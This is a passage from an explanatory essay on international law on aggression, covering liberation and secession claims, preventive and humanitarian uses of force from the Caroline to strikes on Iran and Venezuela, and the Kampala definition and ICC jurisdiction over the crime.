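The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. In 1987 President Reagan told the Senate that a conflict's legal category should not depend on "one's view of the moral qualities of each conflict". His objection is weaker against the protocol than it would be against Article 7, because wrongly calling a rebellion a liberation war under the protocol gives more prisoners protection, while the same mistake under Article 7 may give a foreign government an excuse to fuel a war.

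### Does the exemption survive in the Kampala amendments?

The Kampala amendments of 2010, which define the crime of aggression for individual leaders, copy the list of acts in Article 3 but not Article 7. A liberation leader would rarely need the exemption, because only someone in a position to control or direct a state's actions can commit the crime. The omission matters for a president who arms or sends fighters to help a movement abroad.

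One reading is that the exemption survives, because the amendments classify the listed acts as aggression "in accordance with" Resolution 3314, which contains the whole Definition, and Article 8 requires the Definition's provisions to be read together. Another reading is that it does not survive, because the negotiators knew about Article 7 and chose not to copy it. Article 7 also limits only "this Definition", and the amendments are a separate text.

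The first answer is a little stronger in a criminal trial, because the Court's statute requires judges to resolve ambiguity in a crime's definition in favour of the accused. But it would not help the accused much, because a judge who accepted that Article 7 still applied would then have to interpret it, and could adopt the American reading, which does not protect a state's armed support.

### Secession as a remedy

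With most colonies gone, separatists have turned to a related argument, called remedial secession, that a people inside an existing state may leave if the government denies them any meaningful part in public life or persecutes them severely. Supporters derive this from the 1970 declaration, which protects the territorial integrity of states whose government represents the whole people "without distinction as to race, creed or colour". They infer that a state whose government fails this test loses that protection.

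Courts have avoided endorsing a right of oppressed peoples to secede, known as remedial secession. In 1998 Canada's Supreme Court said it was unclear whether such a right existed, and that Quebec would not qualify because its people were not oppressed. In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia had not violated international law, but it declined to decide whether Kosovo had a right to secede. It noted that states held radically different views on remedial secession.

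Even if a people has the right to secede, a foreign army does not necessarily have the right to help it. In his *Nicaragua* dissent, Judge Schwebel accepted that states could give moral, political and humanitarian help to a people struggling for self-determination, but not troops or weapons. The Soviet Union and Algeria would have disagreed about weapons, at least for peoples under colonial rule.

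### Donetsk and Luhansk

On 21 February 2022 Russia recognised the "people's republics" of Donetsk and Luhansk, which Russian-backed separatists had declared in eastern Ukraine in 2014, and signed treaties of mutual assistance with them. On 23 February the Kremlin announced that their leaders had asked for military help, and the next morning Russia invaded Ukraine. President Putin separately claimed self-defence. When he annexed the two regions that September, along with Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, he cited the Charter's words on the self-determination of peoples.

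The claim fails nearly every condition its supporters could propose. Neither region was a colony, and about 84 per cent of voters in each had backed Ukrainian independence in 1991. Russia itself had argued in the Kosovo proceedings that secession was allowed only in "truly extreme circumstances", such as an armed attack that threatened a people's existence. Civilians had died on both sides of the front line since 2014, but UN monitors counted 25 civilian deaths from the conflict in 2021. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice said it had seen no evidence for Russia's allegation of genocide.

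The request for help was also defective because it came from separatist areas that, as the European Court of Human Rights found in January 2023, had been under Russia's effective control since May 2014. A state cannot set up a government on its neighbour's land and then treat that government's invitation as the neighbour's consent. The League of Nations rejected the same argument in 1939, when the Soviet Union used it against Finland. Even a valid request from Donetsk would not have justified sending troops towards Kyiv.

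The General Assembly's resolution of 2 March 2022 on the invasion also condemned Russia's recognition of Donetsk and Luhansk as a violation of Ukraine's territorial integrity. On the night of the recognition, Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani, had told the Security Council that African states too had inherited borders they did not draw, and had accepted them because pursuing ethnically uniform states would have meant endless war.

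### Can a just cause be an exception?

The 1933 and 1974 definitions were meant to identify an aggressor by what it did. An exemption for liberation requires someone to decide first whether the rebels are a people, whether their rulers oppress them, and whether the foreign helper wants to free them or take their land. Governments dispute these questions more fiercely than they dispute who crossed a border. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with Article 5, under which no political consideration can justify aggression. A government that relies on Article 7 can avoid that rule by claiming its conduct was never aggression.

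But a ban with no exemption favours whoever holds power when it takes effect. Portugal had conquered its colonies and was using force to keep them. Under the Definition's list, its army could fight Mozambicans for years without committing aggression, because Mozambique was not a state. Tanzania, however, risked becoming an aggressor by helping them. The preamble says states must not use armed force to deprive peoples of self-determination, but it attaches no consequence to doing so. Without an exemption, the law would have barred other states from giving armed help to opponents of Portuguese rule in Africa and white-minority rule in Rhodesia, however long those governments refused to negotiate.

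That is a good argument for some exemption, but not for one as vague as Article 7's. The General Assembly already keeps a list of territories that do not govern themselves, and if the exemption had been tied to that list, states would have known in advance where it applied. It would have covered Mozambique but not Donetsk. It would also have excluded East Pakistan, where the need was greatest, because governments would hardly have agreed to list parts of one another's countries.

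A list of territories would also have needed a rule about the inhabitants' wishes. The Falkland Islands were on the list in 1982, when Argentina invaded them and said it was recovering land that a colonial power had taken. The islanders wanted to remain British, and all but three of about 1,500 voters said so again in a 2013 referendum.

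## Can a state lawfully strike first, or intervene to save lives?

Most governments and lawyers accept that a state may use force to stop an attack that is about to happen. Far fewer accept that it may destroy a weapon an enemy might use years later or, without the Security Council's permission, invade to stop a massacre, though governments have done both. Either act is a first use of force, which is evidence of aggression under Article 2 of the 1974 Definition if the force was unlawful.

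### The Caroline formula

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada held an island in the Niagara River, and an American steamer, the *Caroline*, was bringing them supplies. British forces crossed to the American shore at night, set the ship on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died. Britain called the raid self-defence.

Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, answered in an 1841 letter that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain also had to show that the raiders had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (Squire Law Library, 2017) reproduces the letter. Lawyers still trace the requirements of necessity and proportionality to it.

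The raid is an odd model for striking first. The rebellion had already begun, so the British were interrupting an attack more than anticipating one. The ship was also in a country not at war with Britain, so the case resembles recent "unwilling or unable" claims. Webster's test is almost impossible to meet if taken literally, because a government with time to plan an air raid has had a moment for deliberation.

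### When does the right of self-defence begin?

Article 51 of the Charter preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Marko Milanovic, whose analysis Middle East Eye summarised in June 2025, distinguishes three positions on what this allows.

On the strictest view, the attack must have started. The text supports this most directly, since an attack that somebody fears has not occurred.

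The middle view also allows force against an imminent attack. Its supporters argue that the word "inherent" preserved older customary rights, including the one Webster described. Chatham House (2005), a London research institute, called this view "widely, though not universally, accepted". The International Court of Justice has not settled the matter. In *Nicaragua*, it expressed no view on imminent attacks because the parties had not raised the question.

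The widest view allows a state to use force against a threat that may develop later. Lawyers usually call this preventive self-defence. In Articles of War's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, a Dutch professor of military law, objects that this would make self-defence almost the same as preventive war.

Much of the current argument is about the word "imminent". It traditionally meant that the attack was close in time. Britain, Australia and the United States now also consider how destructive the attack would be, what the enemy has done before and whether there will be another chance to stop it. An attack months away could then count as imminent if now is the "last window of opportunity" to stop it. That reading comes close to the widest view unless it also requires evidence that the enemy means to attack. Gill would require proof of concrete steps towards an attack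 and the capacity to carry it out in the foreseeable future.

### Preventive force from Osirak to Ukraine

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed Iraq would use to make bombs. Israel claimed self-defence. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter, and all fifteen members voted for it, including the United States. The American government explained that there was no evidence Iraq had been planning an attack, and that a state's capacity to destroy another was not enough to justify force against it. The resolution did not call the raid "aggression", but the General Assembly did in November.

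The United States seemed to change its position after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of September 2002 argued that because hostile states and terrorists might use weapons of mass destruction without warning, the United States should act first, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". But when it invaded Iraq the following March, its legal argument was that Iraq had broken the Security Council's ceasefire terms. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, rejected preventive force without the Council's approval, warning that allowing one state to use it would mean allowing every state to do so.

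Russia's invasion of Ukraine illustrates the panel's point. In its *Letter dated 24 February 2022* (2022), the Russian Federation sent the UN a speech by President Putin as its report under Article 51. Putin claimed to be helping Donetsk and Luhansk, but he also argued that NATO's military presence in Ukraine threatened Russia's existence and that a clash was only a matter of time. He said the Soviet Union had tried to avoid provoking Germany before Germany invaded in 1941, and that Russia would not make that mistake again.

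Ukraine had not attacked Russia, was not about to, and did not belong to NATO, so the claim fails on both the strict and the middle view. On the widest view it would be much harder to dismiss, because a government can nearly always say that a neighbour is growing more dangerous.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, hitting nuclear sites, missile facilities, commanders and scientists. Nicholas Tsagourias, a British law professor, argues that this was lawful in *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025). He notes that Israel told the Security Council it had used its last window of opportunity, and that the head of the UN's nuclear agency had said in April that Iran was months, not years, from being able to have a weapon. He also argues that a country that waits for a nuclear strike may have nothing left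 to defend itself with.

Gill replies that nothing showed Iran preparing a nuclear attack on anyone, and that talks were still under way when the bombing began. His answer is better, because the agency estimated when Iran could have a bomb, not whether it had decided to use one. Israel's letter of 17 June was also vague about the law. Adil Haque noted in Just Security, an online law journal, that the letter did not expressly mention self-defence or Article 51.

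The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. On 28 February 2026 the two allies attacked again. Khachatryan (2026), in *The Best Available Self-Defense*, reports that nearly nine hundred strikes in the first twelve hours killed Iran's supreme leader and many of its senior commanders.

The American justification changed over the next two months. The United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) told the Council that it was defending itself and Israel under Article 51, and that any judgement of how imminent the threat was had to take account of decades of Iranian misconduct. The U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), published by its legal adviser on 21 April, said that the United States was not relying on imminence. It argued that attacks by Iran and the groups it supports had started an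 armed conflict years earlier, and that, because this conflict had never ended, the United States could resume fighting without a new armed attack or a new assessment of necessity and proportionality.

Brian Finucane, who once helped draft such letters for the American government, answers in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* (2026) that this confuses two bodies of law. One governs how states fight once a conflict exists, and it can apply after the capture of a single soldier. The other governs whether a state may resort to force at all. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful. Finucane adds that President Trump had declared the June war over, and that the memorandum identifies no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States between that war and the next.

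His reply is convincing. If an old conflict were enough, a ceasefire would protect neither side, and any two states that had recently been at war could resume fighting without a new cause.

Iran also invoked Article 51. Khachatryan thinks Iran's first strikes on Israeli and American forces were lawful self-defence. Khachatryan does not think this of its attacks on a gas complex in Abu Dhabi, a Saudi pipeline and a hotel in Dubai, because neither the United Arab Emirates nor Saudi Arabia had attacked Iran. On 11 March the Security Council demanded that Iran stop attacking seven neighbouring states, with thirteen members in favour and Russia and China abstaining. The resolution did not mention the strikes of 28 February.

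Other governments were divided. Canada and Australia supported the American action within hours, while Britain, France and Germany said jointly that they had taken no part (Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026)). Spain, and later Italy, rejected the operation as unlawful. UN Secretary-General António Guterres condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation (OPB's *Here's how world leaders are reacting to the US-Israel strikes on Iran* (2026)). In November, Iran's foreign minister argued in a newspaper article that the attack had broken the Charter (Hindustan Times' *Iran's foreign minister Abbas Araghchi accuses US and Israel* (2026)).

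### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from 24 March 1999 to stop its forces' violence against the Albanian majority in Kosovo, then a Serbian province. The alliance had no mandate from the Security Council, where Russia and China opposed the campaign. Two days into the campaign, Russia proposed a resolution demanding that the bombing end. Only China and Namibia joined Russia in voting for it, and twelve members voted against.

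Few NATO governments claimed a general legal right to intervene to save lives. Britain described the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia as an exceptional measure to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe, and Belgium defended it before the International Court of Justice as lawful humanitarian intervention. Others stressed how unusual the situation was, partly because they did not want other states to copy them.

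In 2000 an independent commission set up by Sweden's prime minister called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Security Council had not authorised it and it was not self-defence, but the commission considered it legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. However, Yugoslav forces drove out most of Kosovo's roughly 850,000 refugees after the bombing began, and Human Rights Watch estimated that NATO killed about 500 civilians. The refugees were able to go home that summer, though, which they might not have done without the bombing.

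Most states refused to treat the episode as a precedent. In April 2000 the Group of 77, which then represented 133 developing countries, rejected a "so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention", which it said had no basis in the Charter. Many of its members were former colonies, and European powers had often described conquest as rescue. In 2005 the UN's members accepted a "responsibility to protect" people from mass atrocities, but only the Council could authorise force for that purpose. At Kampala in 2010 the United States tried and failed to exempt humanitarian intervention from the crime of aggression.

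### Britain's conditions for Syria

Britain is the most prominent of the few states that claim a legal right. On 14 April 2018 it joined the United States and France in firing missiles at Syrian chemical weapons sites, a week after a gas attack killed dozens of people in the town of Douma. The British government published its legal position the same day. It said that a state may use force without the Council's authority on three conditions:

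1. There is convincing evidence, generally accepted by the international community as a whole, of extreme and large-scale humanitarian distress that needs urgent relief.
2. It is objectively clear that there is no practicable alternative to force if lives are to be saved.
3. The force is necessary and proportionate to the aim of relieving that suffering, and strictly limited to it in time and scope.

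These conditions are narrow enough to exclude most invasions, but Britain itself judged whether its missile strikes met them. Russia denied that Syria had used gas at Douma, and international inspectors first reached the site a week after the strikes. They later concluded that the Syrian air force was responsible, so Britain was right about the gas attack, but it had acted before anyone independent could confirm this. A few missiles also did little to protect Syrians from the government's ordinary bombs.

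A Russian draft resolution condemning the strikes got three votes in favour, eight against and four abstentions. Voting against it did not mean accepting Britain's doctrine, which neither France nor the United States adopted. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) describes the states that claim such a right as "a tiny minority".

### Venezuela and the state of the law

On 3 January 2026, American forces struck Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, and flew them to New York to face drug charges. Venezuela wrote to the Security Council that day, accusing the United States of armed attacks and reserving the right to defend itself (Security Council Report, 2026).

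The American government mostly called the raid a law enforcement operation, but a criminal indictment gives a government no right to bomb the country where the suspect lives. Reuters' *Legality of US capture of Venezuela's Maduro in focus at United Nations* (2026) reported that Washington had cited Article 51. But Alexianu's *Has the U.S. Operation Against Maduro Changed the Prohibition on the Use of Force?* (2026) found only a passing reference in a television interview, and no self-defence report to the Security Council.

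Alexianu cites a survey in which 119 states criticised the operation, 46 states and organisations gave mixed or neutral responses, and 25 states supported it. None of the supporters argued that it was legal. Greece's prime minister said this was not the time to discuss its legality. France's president had welcomed Maduro's capture, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the French envoy told the Council the operation went against the ban on force.

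These cases have probably not changed the law. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice said that a state which breaks a customary rule may help to modify it if it claims a new right and other states share that claim in principle. The United States claimed no new right over Venezuela, so there was no claim for other states to share. It did make a legal argument over Iran, but most of its supporters endorsed its aims and avoided the legal question. Belgium's foreign minister said that the strikes broke the rules but were still "justified for global security". Lawyers also widely regard the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm, which states can change only by near-universal agreement.

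The rule has still lost some of its influence. IFHV (2026), a German research institute, compares Venezuela with the 2003 invasion of Iraq and concludes that international law now matters less in governments' arguments. In 2003 the United States at least felt obliged to justify the invasion with an interpretation of the Security Council's resolutions.

### What happens to the first-use rule?

Because the presumption in Article 2 covers only unlawful force, each claimed exception affects it differently.

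| Claim | Does the first strike break the Charter? | Effect on the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| No force before an attack | Yes, unless the Council authorised it | It applies to whoever strikes first |
| Force against an imminent attack | Not if the attack was imminent | It depends on evidence of what the other side was about to do |
| Force against a later threat | Not if the threat was serious enough | Little is left of it, since rivals can each claim to be threatened |
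| A legal right to intervene to save lives | Not if conditions like Britain's were met | It depends on what was happening inside the target state |
| "Illegal but legitimate" intervention | Yes | It applies, but the Council may clear the intervener |

The last row describes Kosovo, where the Council refused to condemn NATO but never cleared it. The presumption against NATO therefore stands on Mexico's 1974 reading of Article 2, but not on the American one.

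### Pretexts, rescue and the quicker attacker

The main argument against exceptions is that aggressors will use them. Putin used two in a single speech, claiming that Russia was preventing a future attack and saving the people of Donbas from genocide. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* points out that the States that can use force far from home have the most to gain from a wider right to do so.

Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, two Israeli law professors, make the opposing case in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). They argue that Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades and the Council did not remove the threat, yet the law required Israel to wait until an attack was imminent, when it might be too late. They do not endorse a general right of self-preservation, because any state could abuse it. The State Department goes further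 in its memorandum, saying that a rule against disabling a hostile state's nuclear programme in time would "reward aggression".

A ban on all force before the first blow would favour whoever attacks first. That is a good reason to allow force against an imminent attack, but not against more distant threats. American forces gathered near Iran for weeks before 28 February while Trump threatened to use them. If Iran had struck those forces first, it would have had a stronger claim to be stopping an imminent attack than the United States had on 28 February. A right to act against more distant threats would have allowed each side to attack even sooner.

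The argument for intervening to save lives is harder to answer, because people facing massacre cannot wait for the Security Council to agree. But a legal right to intervene would probably save fewer people than its supporters hope. Governments have seldom offered to intervene in Myanmar, Sudan or Ethiopia, and the cost and danger deterred them at least as much as the Charter did.

If such interventions stay illegal but are sometimes excused, the intervener at least has to explain itself. But governments tend to excuse their friends, as the Belgian minister's remark about Iran suggests. A General Assembly vote under the Uniting for Peace procedure would be a better test, since no state has a veto there. Neither NATO in 1999 nor the United States and Israel in 2026 asked for one.

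## When is an act of aggression a crime by individual leaders?

A leader commits the crime of aggression by planning, preparing, starting or carrying out an act of aggression that manifestly violates the UN Charter. States agreed on this definition for the International Criminal Court in June 2010, at a conference in Kampala, Uganda. An open invasion clearly meets this definition, but most small attacks do not. Some large attacks may not either, if their legality is in real dispute.

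### Crimes against peace

The 1945 charter of the Nuremberg tribunal defined "crimes against peace" as planning, preparing, initiating or waging a war of aggression or a war in breach of treaties, or joining a conspiracy to do so. The tribunal tried all twenty-two defendants for conspiracy and convicted eight. It also tried sixteen of them for planning or waging the wars and convicted twelve. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, received a life sentence for crimes against peace alone. In 1948 the Tokyo tribunal judged 25 Japanese leaders and convicted 24 of them of crimes against peace.

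Liability did not extend far below the top leaders. The Nuremberg judges acquitted Albert Speer, the armaments minister, of the aggression charges because he took office after the wars were well under way. They acquitted Hjalmar Schacht, who had financed Germany's rearmament, because the prosecution had not proved that he knew of plans to attack anyone. Karl Dönitz's case was closer. He commanded only the submarines in 1939 and had no part in the planning, but the judges convicted him of waging aggressive war.

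American military tribunals in Nuremberg then tried officials, generals and industrialists. According to Volker Nerlich, an international criminal lawyer, prosecutors charged crimes against peace in four of these cases and won only five convictions, all in the Ministries Case against senior government officials. The judges later set aside two of them. The tribunals acquitted army commanders and the directors of the chemical company IG Farben of this charge. In the generals' trial, the test was whether a person had the power to "shape or influence" state policy, whatever his rank.

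### From a guide for the Council to a criminal law

The 1974 Definition was poorly suited to a criminal court. It leaves discretion to the Security Council, which suits a political body responding to a crisis, but a criminal defendant should have been able to find out beforehand what the law forbade. The Definition also doesn't specify what an individual must have done or known to be guilty, and it doesn't define the one act it calls a crime, a "war of aggression". Wilmshurst's note for the UN General Assembly quotes the International Law Commission's view in 1994 that the text was not a definition "for judicial use", though it offered some guidance.

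*The Kampala Compromise on the Crime of Aggression* (Kreß and von Holtzendorff, 2010) describes the later negotiations, in which Kreß was a German delegate. Many non-aligned states wanted to adopt the 1974 list unchanged, while many NATO members insisted on a higher bar for criminal conduct. A 2002 draft required a "flagrant" violation and included an option to cover only wars of aggression and attacks that aimed at or led to occupation or annexation. By 2009 a working group had settled on the 1974 list plus a threshold, now worded as a "manifest" violation. The main alternative was a test of the attacking state's intent. Kreß and von Holtzendorff think that would have captured the crime better, but governments had already failed to agree about intent in 1974.

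### What prosecutors have to prove

The result is Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute, the Court's founding treaty. The ICC Review Conference's *The crime of aggression* (2010) contains the article's text, the Elements of Crimes that help judges apply it, and seven "understandings" on how to interpret the amendments.

The accused must be "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action. This excludes ordinary soldiers, and a separate clause stops prosecutors from charging them with helping to commit the crime. Just Security's *The Leadership Clause in the Crime of Aggression* traces the wording to a 1997 German proposal, which replaced the older phrase "shape or influence". The new phrase is narrower. The post-war tribunals accepted in principle that an industrialist could be guilty, but few industrialists control or direct a state. *The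 Crime of Aggression and Modes of Liability* (2017) argues that control need not be complete, because otherwise no leader in a system of checks and balances would qualify.

The leader must have planned, prepared, initiated or executed the act. The act must also take place, so generals who draw up an invasion that never happens have not committed the crime. It is unsettled whether they could be guilty of attempting it. Kreß doubts that the idea of an attempt makes sense for something a whole state does.

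The act itself must be a state's use of armed force against another state. Article 8 bis copies all seven acts on the 1974 list and the general formula that precedes them. Kreß and von Holtzendorff think an unlisted act can also qualify if it fits the formula. They add that the 1974 presumption against the state that used force first does not apply before the Court.

Michael Glennon, an American law professor, pointed out that the copied list, read alone, could make even a military operation in self-defence an "act of aggression". Kreß and von Holtzendorff reply that judges must read the list together with Article 6 of the Definition, which preserves lawful uses of force, and with the requirement of a manifest violation.

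Finally, the leader must have known the facts that made the use of force manifestly illegal. The Elements of Crimes do not require prosecutors to prove that the leader had formed any view of the law. A president who knew that nobody was about to attack could not escape conviction by showing that a lawyer had approved the invasion. This rule is strict, but Kreß and von Holtzendorff consider it fair because the "manifest" threshold already excludes cases in which the law is truly doubtful.

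### What makes a violation manifest?

Under Article 8 bis, the "character, gravity and scale" of a violation must make it manifest. Gravity and scale concern how serious and how extensive the use of force was, while character mainly concerns whether it was clearly illegal. The ban on force clearly applies in some cases, but its application in others is disputed. Most of the governments that insisted on the threshold wanted to keep the disputed cases out of court.

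Understanding 6 calls aggression the most serious and dangerous form of illegal force and requires judges to consider all the circumstances, including the gravity of the acts and their consequences. Understanding 7 says that the three components "must be sufficient" to justify a finding that the violation was manifest, and that none can meet the standard by itself.

That last statement fits poorly with the article. If "character, gravity and scale" means all three are required, there was no need to say that one is not enough, and saying so suggests that two might be. The drafting history explains the wording. Germany's first version said that each component must "independently be sufficient". Canada objected that an act should count even if it was almost manifest in one respect and definitely manifest in the other two. The negotiators dropped "independently", and the United States then asked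 for the sentence saying that one component is not enough, to exclude cases in which the other two were completely absent.

Koh and Buchwald, who represented the United States at Kampala, argue in *The Crime of Aggression* (2015) that the three components (character, gravity and scale) must all be present. *The Advocate* (2022), a Canadian lawyers' magazine, goes a little further and says that the violation must be overt in each. Kreß and von Holtzendorff agree that judges must always look at all three. They think gravity and scale can be present to different degrees, but that the character component always requires the illegality to be reasonably uncontroversial.

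The disagreement would matter after an almost bloodless conquest, such as Russia's seizure of Crimea from Ukraine in early 2014. The seizure was large and clearly illegal, but its gravity would be arguable if judges measured it by the number of deaths. If the violation had to be manifest in every respect, the planners might go free. Kreß and von Holtzendorff's reading would make a conviction easier, which is the better result, because a leader should not benefit from overwhelming the victim too quickly for it to fight.

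The judges might not have to follow the understandings. Koh and Buchwald cite the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that the Court may ignore the understandings unless every member state adopts them. The French international lawyer Alain Pellet, in *Response to Koh and Buchwald's Article*, finds it inconceivable that judges would fail to take full account of Understandings 6 and 7, because the conference adopted them by consensus alongside the definition.

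### The American proposal on humanitarian intervention

The United States had stayed out of the working group that wrote the definition and came to Kampala as an observer. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *International Criminal Court Review Conference* (2010), a report by congressional staff who attended, records the US objections. One was that nobody could tell how "manifest" would apply to force used to prevent genocide or similar crimes.

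On 4 June 2010 Harold Koh told the conference that people who plan such efforts "should not run the risk of prosecution", whatever states thought of the efforts' legality. His delegation then proposed an understanding that would have protected them. Germany, which was handling the consultations, saw no chance of agreement and left the proposal out. Kreß and von Holtzendorff say that delegates were unwilling to settle so important a question in the last hours of a conference, and did not necessarily disagree with the proposal's substance. Pellet, who regrets the outcome, thinks delegates were also suspicious of Koh's delegation because it championed military intervention and wanted only the Security Council to identify acts of aggression.

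Germany's draft of Understanding 6 included a weaker form of the idea, which would have had judges consider "the purposes for which force was used". Iran asked for wording closer to Article 2 of the 1974 Definition, and the reference to purposes was dropped, as it had been from Article 2 itself in 1974. Koh later suggested that countries ratifying the amendments opt out of them for interventions against atrocities, according to Columbia Law School's *The International Criminal Court and the Crime of Aggression*.

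### An invasion, an airstrike and a rescue

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a clear case of the crime. Russian troops attacked on several fronts, the war has killed tens of thousands of people, and Russia had no credible claim of self-defence. President Putin directed the invasion. His defence minister and chief of the general staff probably held enough power to be liable too, but a battalion commander did not. Belarus let Russia invade from its territory, which is one of the seven listed acts of aggression, so its president could also be liable.

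Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor would probably not qualify. Bombardment is on the list of acts of aggression, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as illegal, so its character was clear enough. But it was a single attack by a few aircraft that killed about ten people. The Advocate concludes that no transient use of unlawful force would seem to meet the threshold. Duration cannot be the only test, though, because a short attack can do enormous damage. The first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026 was clearly grave and large in scale, so a trial over it would mainly concern the attack's character.

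NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 also had gravity and scale. Before the Kampala conference, the American Branch of the International Law Association argued that the word "manifest" was enough to exclude humanitarian intervention from the crime, because it kept grey areas out of court. Pellet thinks judges can consider a humanitarian purpose as part of the act's "character". Tom Dannenbaum argues that aggression is criminal because it involves killing without justification, not because it infringes sovereignty. His account would also favour a genuine rescue. The Advocate is more cautious, suggesting only that minimal force might be acceptable, for example to deliver relief supplies.

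A prosecutor could argue that there is little doubt humanitarian intervention is illegal, since most states reject any right to it. A conviction over Kosovo would still have been unlikely, because the Security Council had refused to condemn the bombing and the accused would have had the benefit of any ambiguity in the definition.

### Does the threshold protect the wrong people?

The argument for the threshold is that a criminal trial is a poor way to settle legal questions that governments have disputed for decades. Rolf Fife, a Norwegian diplomat involved in the negotiations, warned that the Court could become a forum for "a continuation of politics". A state is still responsible for an illegal raid that is too small for its leaders to be prosecuted, because Understanding 4 limits the definition to the Court's own statute.

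In *What is Aggression?*, O'Connell and Niyazmatov (2012) argue that any serious violation of the ban on force is aggression, and they criticise the Kampala delegates for separating the leader's crime from the state's wrong. This separation can let a leader avoid criminal liability by keeping each raid below the threshold for the crime. The same problem arises with armed attacks, and it is unclear whether judges could count the raids together.

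A leader with good lawyers can also try to create enough legal doubt to prevent a conviction. Pellet counts the 2003 invasion of Iraq among the few true wars of aggression of the previous fifty years. But a defence lawyer would present the American argument that earlier Security Council resolutions authorised the invasion as proof that the law was unclear.

Gravity and scale are easier to defend as filters than character is, because a government cannot argue away the size of an invasion. Judges could make character harder to argue away by asking whether many other states had accepted the attacker's legal claim, not just whether the attacker had made one. This approach has support in the Elements of Crimes, under which "manifest" is an objective qualification. Its drawback is that it would weaken NATO's defence over Kosovo as well as the American one over Iraq.

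### Cyber operations and proxies

The threshold excludes most cyber operations. Article 8 bis took its list of aggressive acts from a 1974 UN resolution, and Koh and Buchwald complain that nothing in the list explains how to treat cyber operations. The clause on "any weapons" might cover computer code that destroys equipment. But Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant without killing anyone, so it would probably have lacked the necessary gravity. Governments also disagree about when a cyber operation counts as force, which would help the accused argue that any violation was not manifest. An operation that burst a dam and killed thousands could qualify, if prosecutors could prove who had ordered it.

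The list also includes the ambiguous 1974 clause on armed bands. A leader who sends fighters to seize a neighbour's province could be liable, but one who only arms and pays them could cite the ruling in *Nicaragua* that arming rebels is not an armed attack. Pellet considers Russia's "masked" military action in eastern Ukraine in 2014 a manifest act of aggression, but probably not a "war of aggression". He uses this example to argue that the Kampala negotiators were right to reject the narrower term, which the United States preferred.

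The commanders of an armed group cannot commit the crime unless they also control or direct a state. The list covers a government that lets another state use its territory for an attack but does not mention letting a terrorist group do so, a gap that Koh and Buchwald criticise. Pellet would go further and treat the groups themselves as possible aggressors. Under the present text, the leaders of al-Qaeda could not have been guilty of aggression for the attacks of 11 September 2001.

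## Why has no international court tried aggression since the 1940s, and will the Ukraine tribunal change that?

No international court has tried anyone for aggression since the Tokyo tribunal gave its judgment in November 1948. For most of that time, none had the power to. The International Criminal Court gained that power in July 2018, but its rules exclude most recent wars, including Russia's war in Ukraine. Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, are therefore setting up a separate tribunal. It could hold the first aggression trial since Tokyo, but it still has no judges, prosecutor or agreed budget, and it cannot try President Putin while he is in office.

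The Security Council created tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s but left aggression out of their statutes. The 1998 Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court listed the crime but left its definition and the conditions for trying it to be decided later.

### Two routes to the International Criminal Court

The Court's members agreed on those conditions and the definition at Kampala in 2010. The text is in the *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2025) of the Assembly of States Parties, the body in which the members meet. Under these conditions, a case can reach the Court in two ways.

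Under Article 15 ter, the Security Council can refer a situation to the prosecutor. The accused may then come from any country, even one that hasn't joined the Court. But a referral needs nine votes and no veto, and the Council has never made one for aggression.

Article 15 bis covers cases that a member state refers or that the prosecutor opens independently. Such a case has to pass three tests:

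1. **Membership.** The Court cannot act if the accused is a national of a non-member, or if the crime took place on a non-member's territory.
2. **Opt-out.** The Court cannot act if the attacking state, though a member, declared beforehand that it did not accept this jurisdiction. Kenya made such a declaration in 2015.
3. **The Security Council.** The prosecutor must notify the UN Secretary-General and check whether the Council has found an act of aggression. If it has, the investigation can begin. If six months pass without a finding, the prosecutor needs permission from the Court's pre-trial judges instead.

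The permanent members of the Security Council had wanted every aggression case to depend on the Council first finding that aggression had occurred. Under the compromise, a case can still go ahead after a delay if the Council makes no finding, and the Court's judges are not bound by any finding it makes. The Council can also suspend an investigation for a year at a time, as it can for the Court's other crimes. Suspension requires a resolution, so any permanent member could veto it and the investigation would continue.

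The membership test for aggression is much stricter than the one for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The Court can try those three if the crime happened on a member's territory or the accused is a member's national. In *Crime of Aggression Negotiations Blocked by France, the United Kingdom, and Canada*, Trahan attributes the special rules for aggression largely to the United States, which does not belong to the Court.

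### Do both states have to accept the amendments?

Many members of the Court have never accepted the Kampala amendments. Lawyers disagree about whether the Court can try the leaders of such a state if it has not opted out and invades a member that has accepted the amendments.

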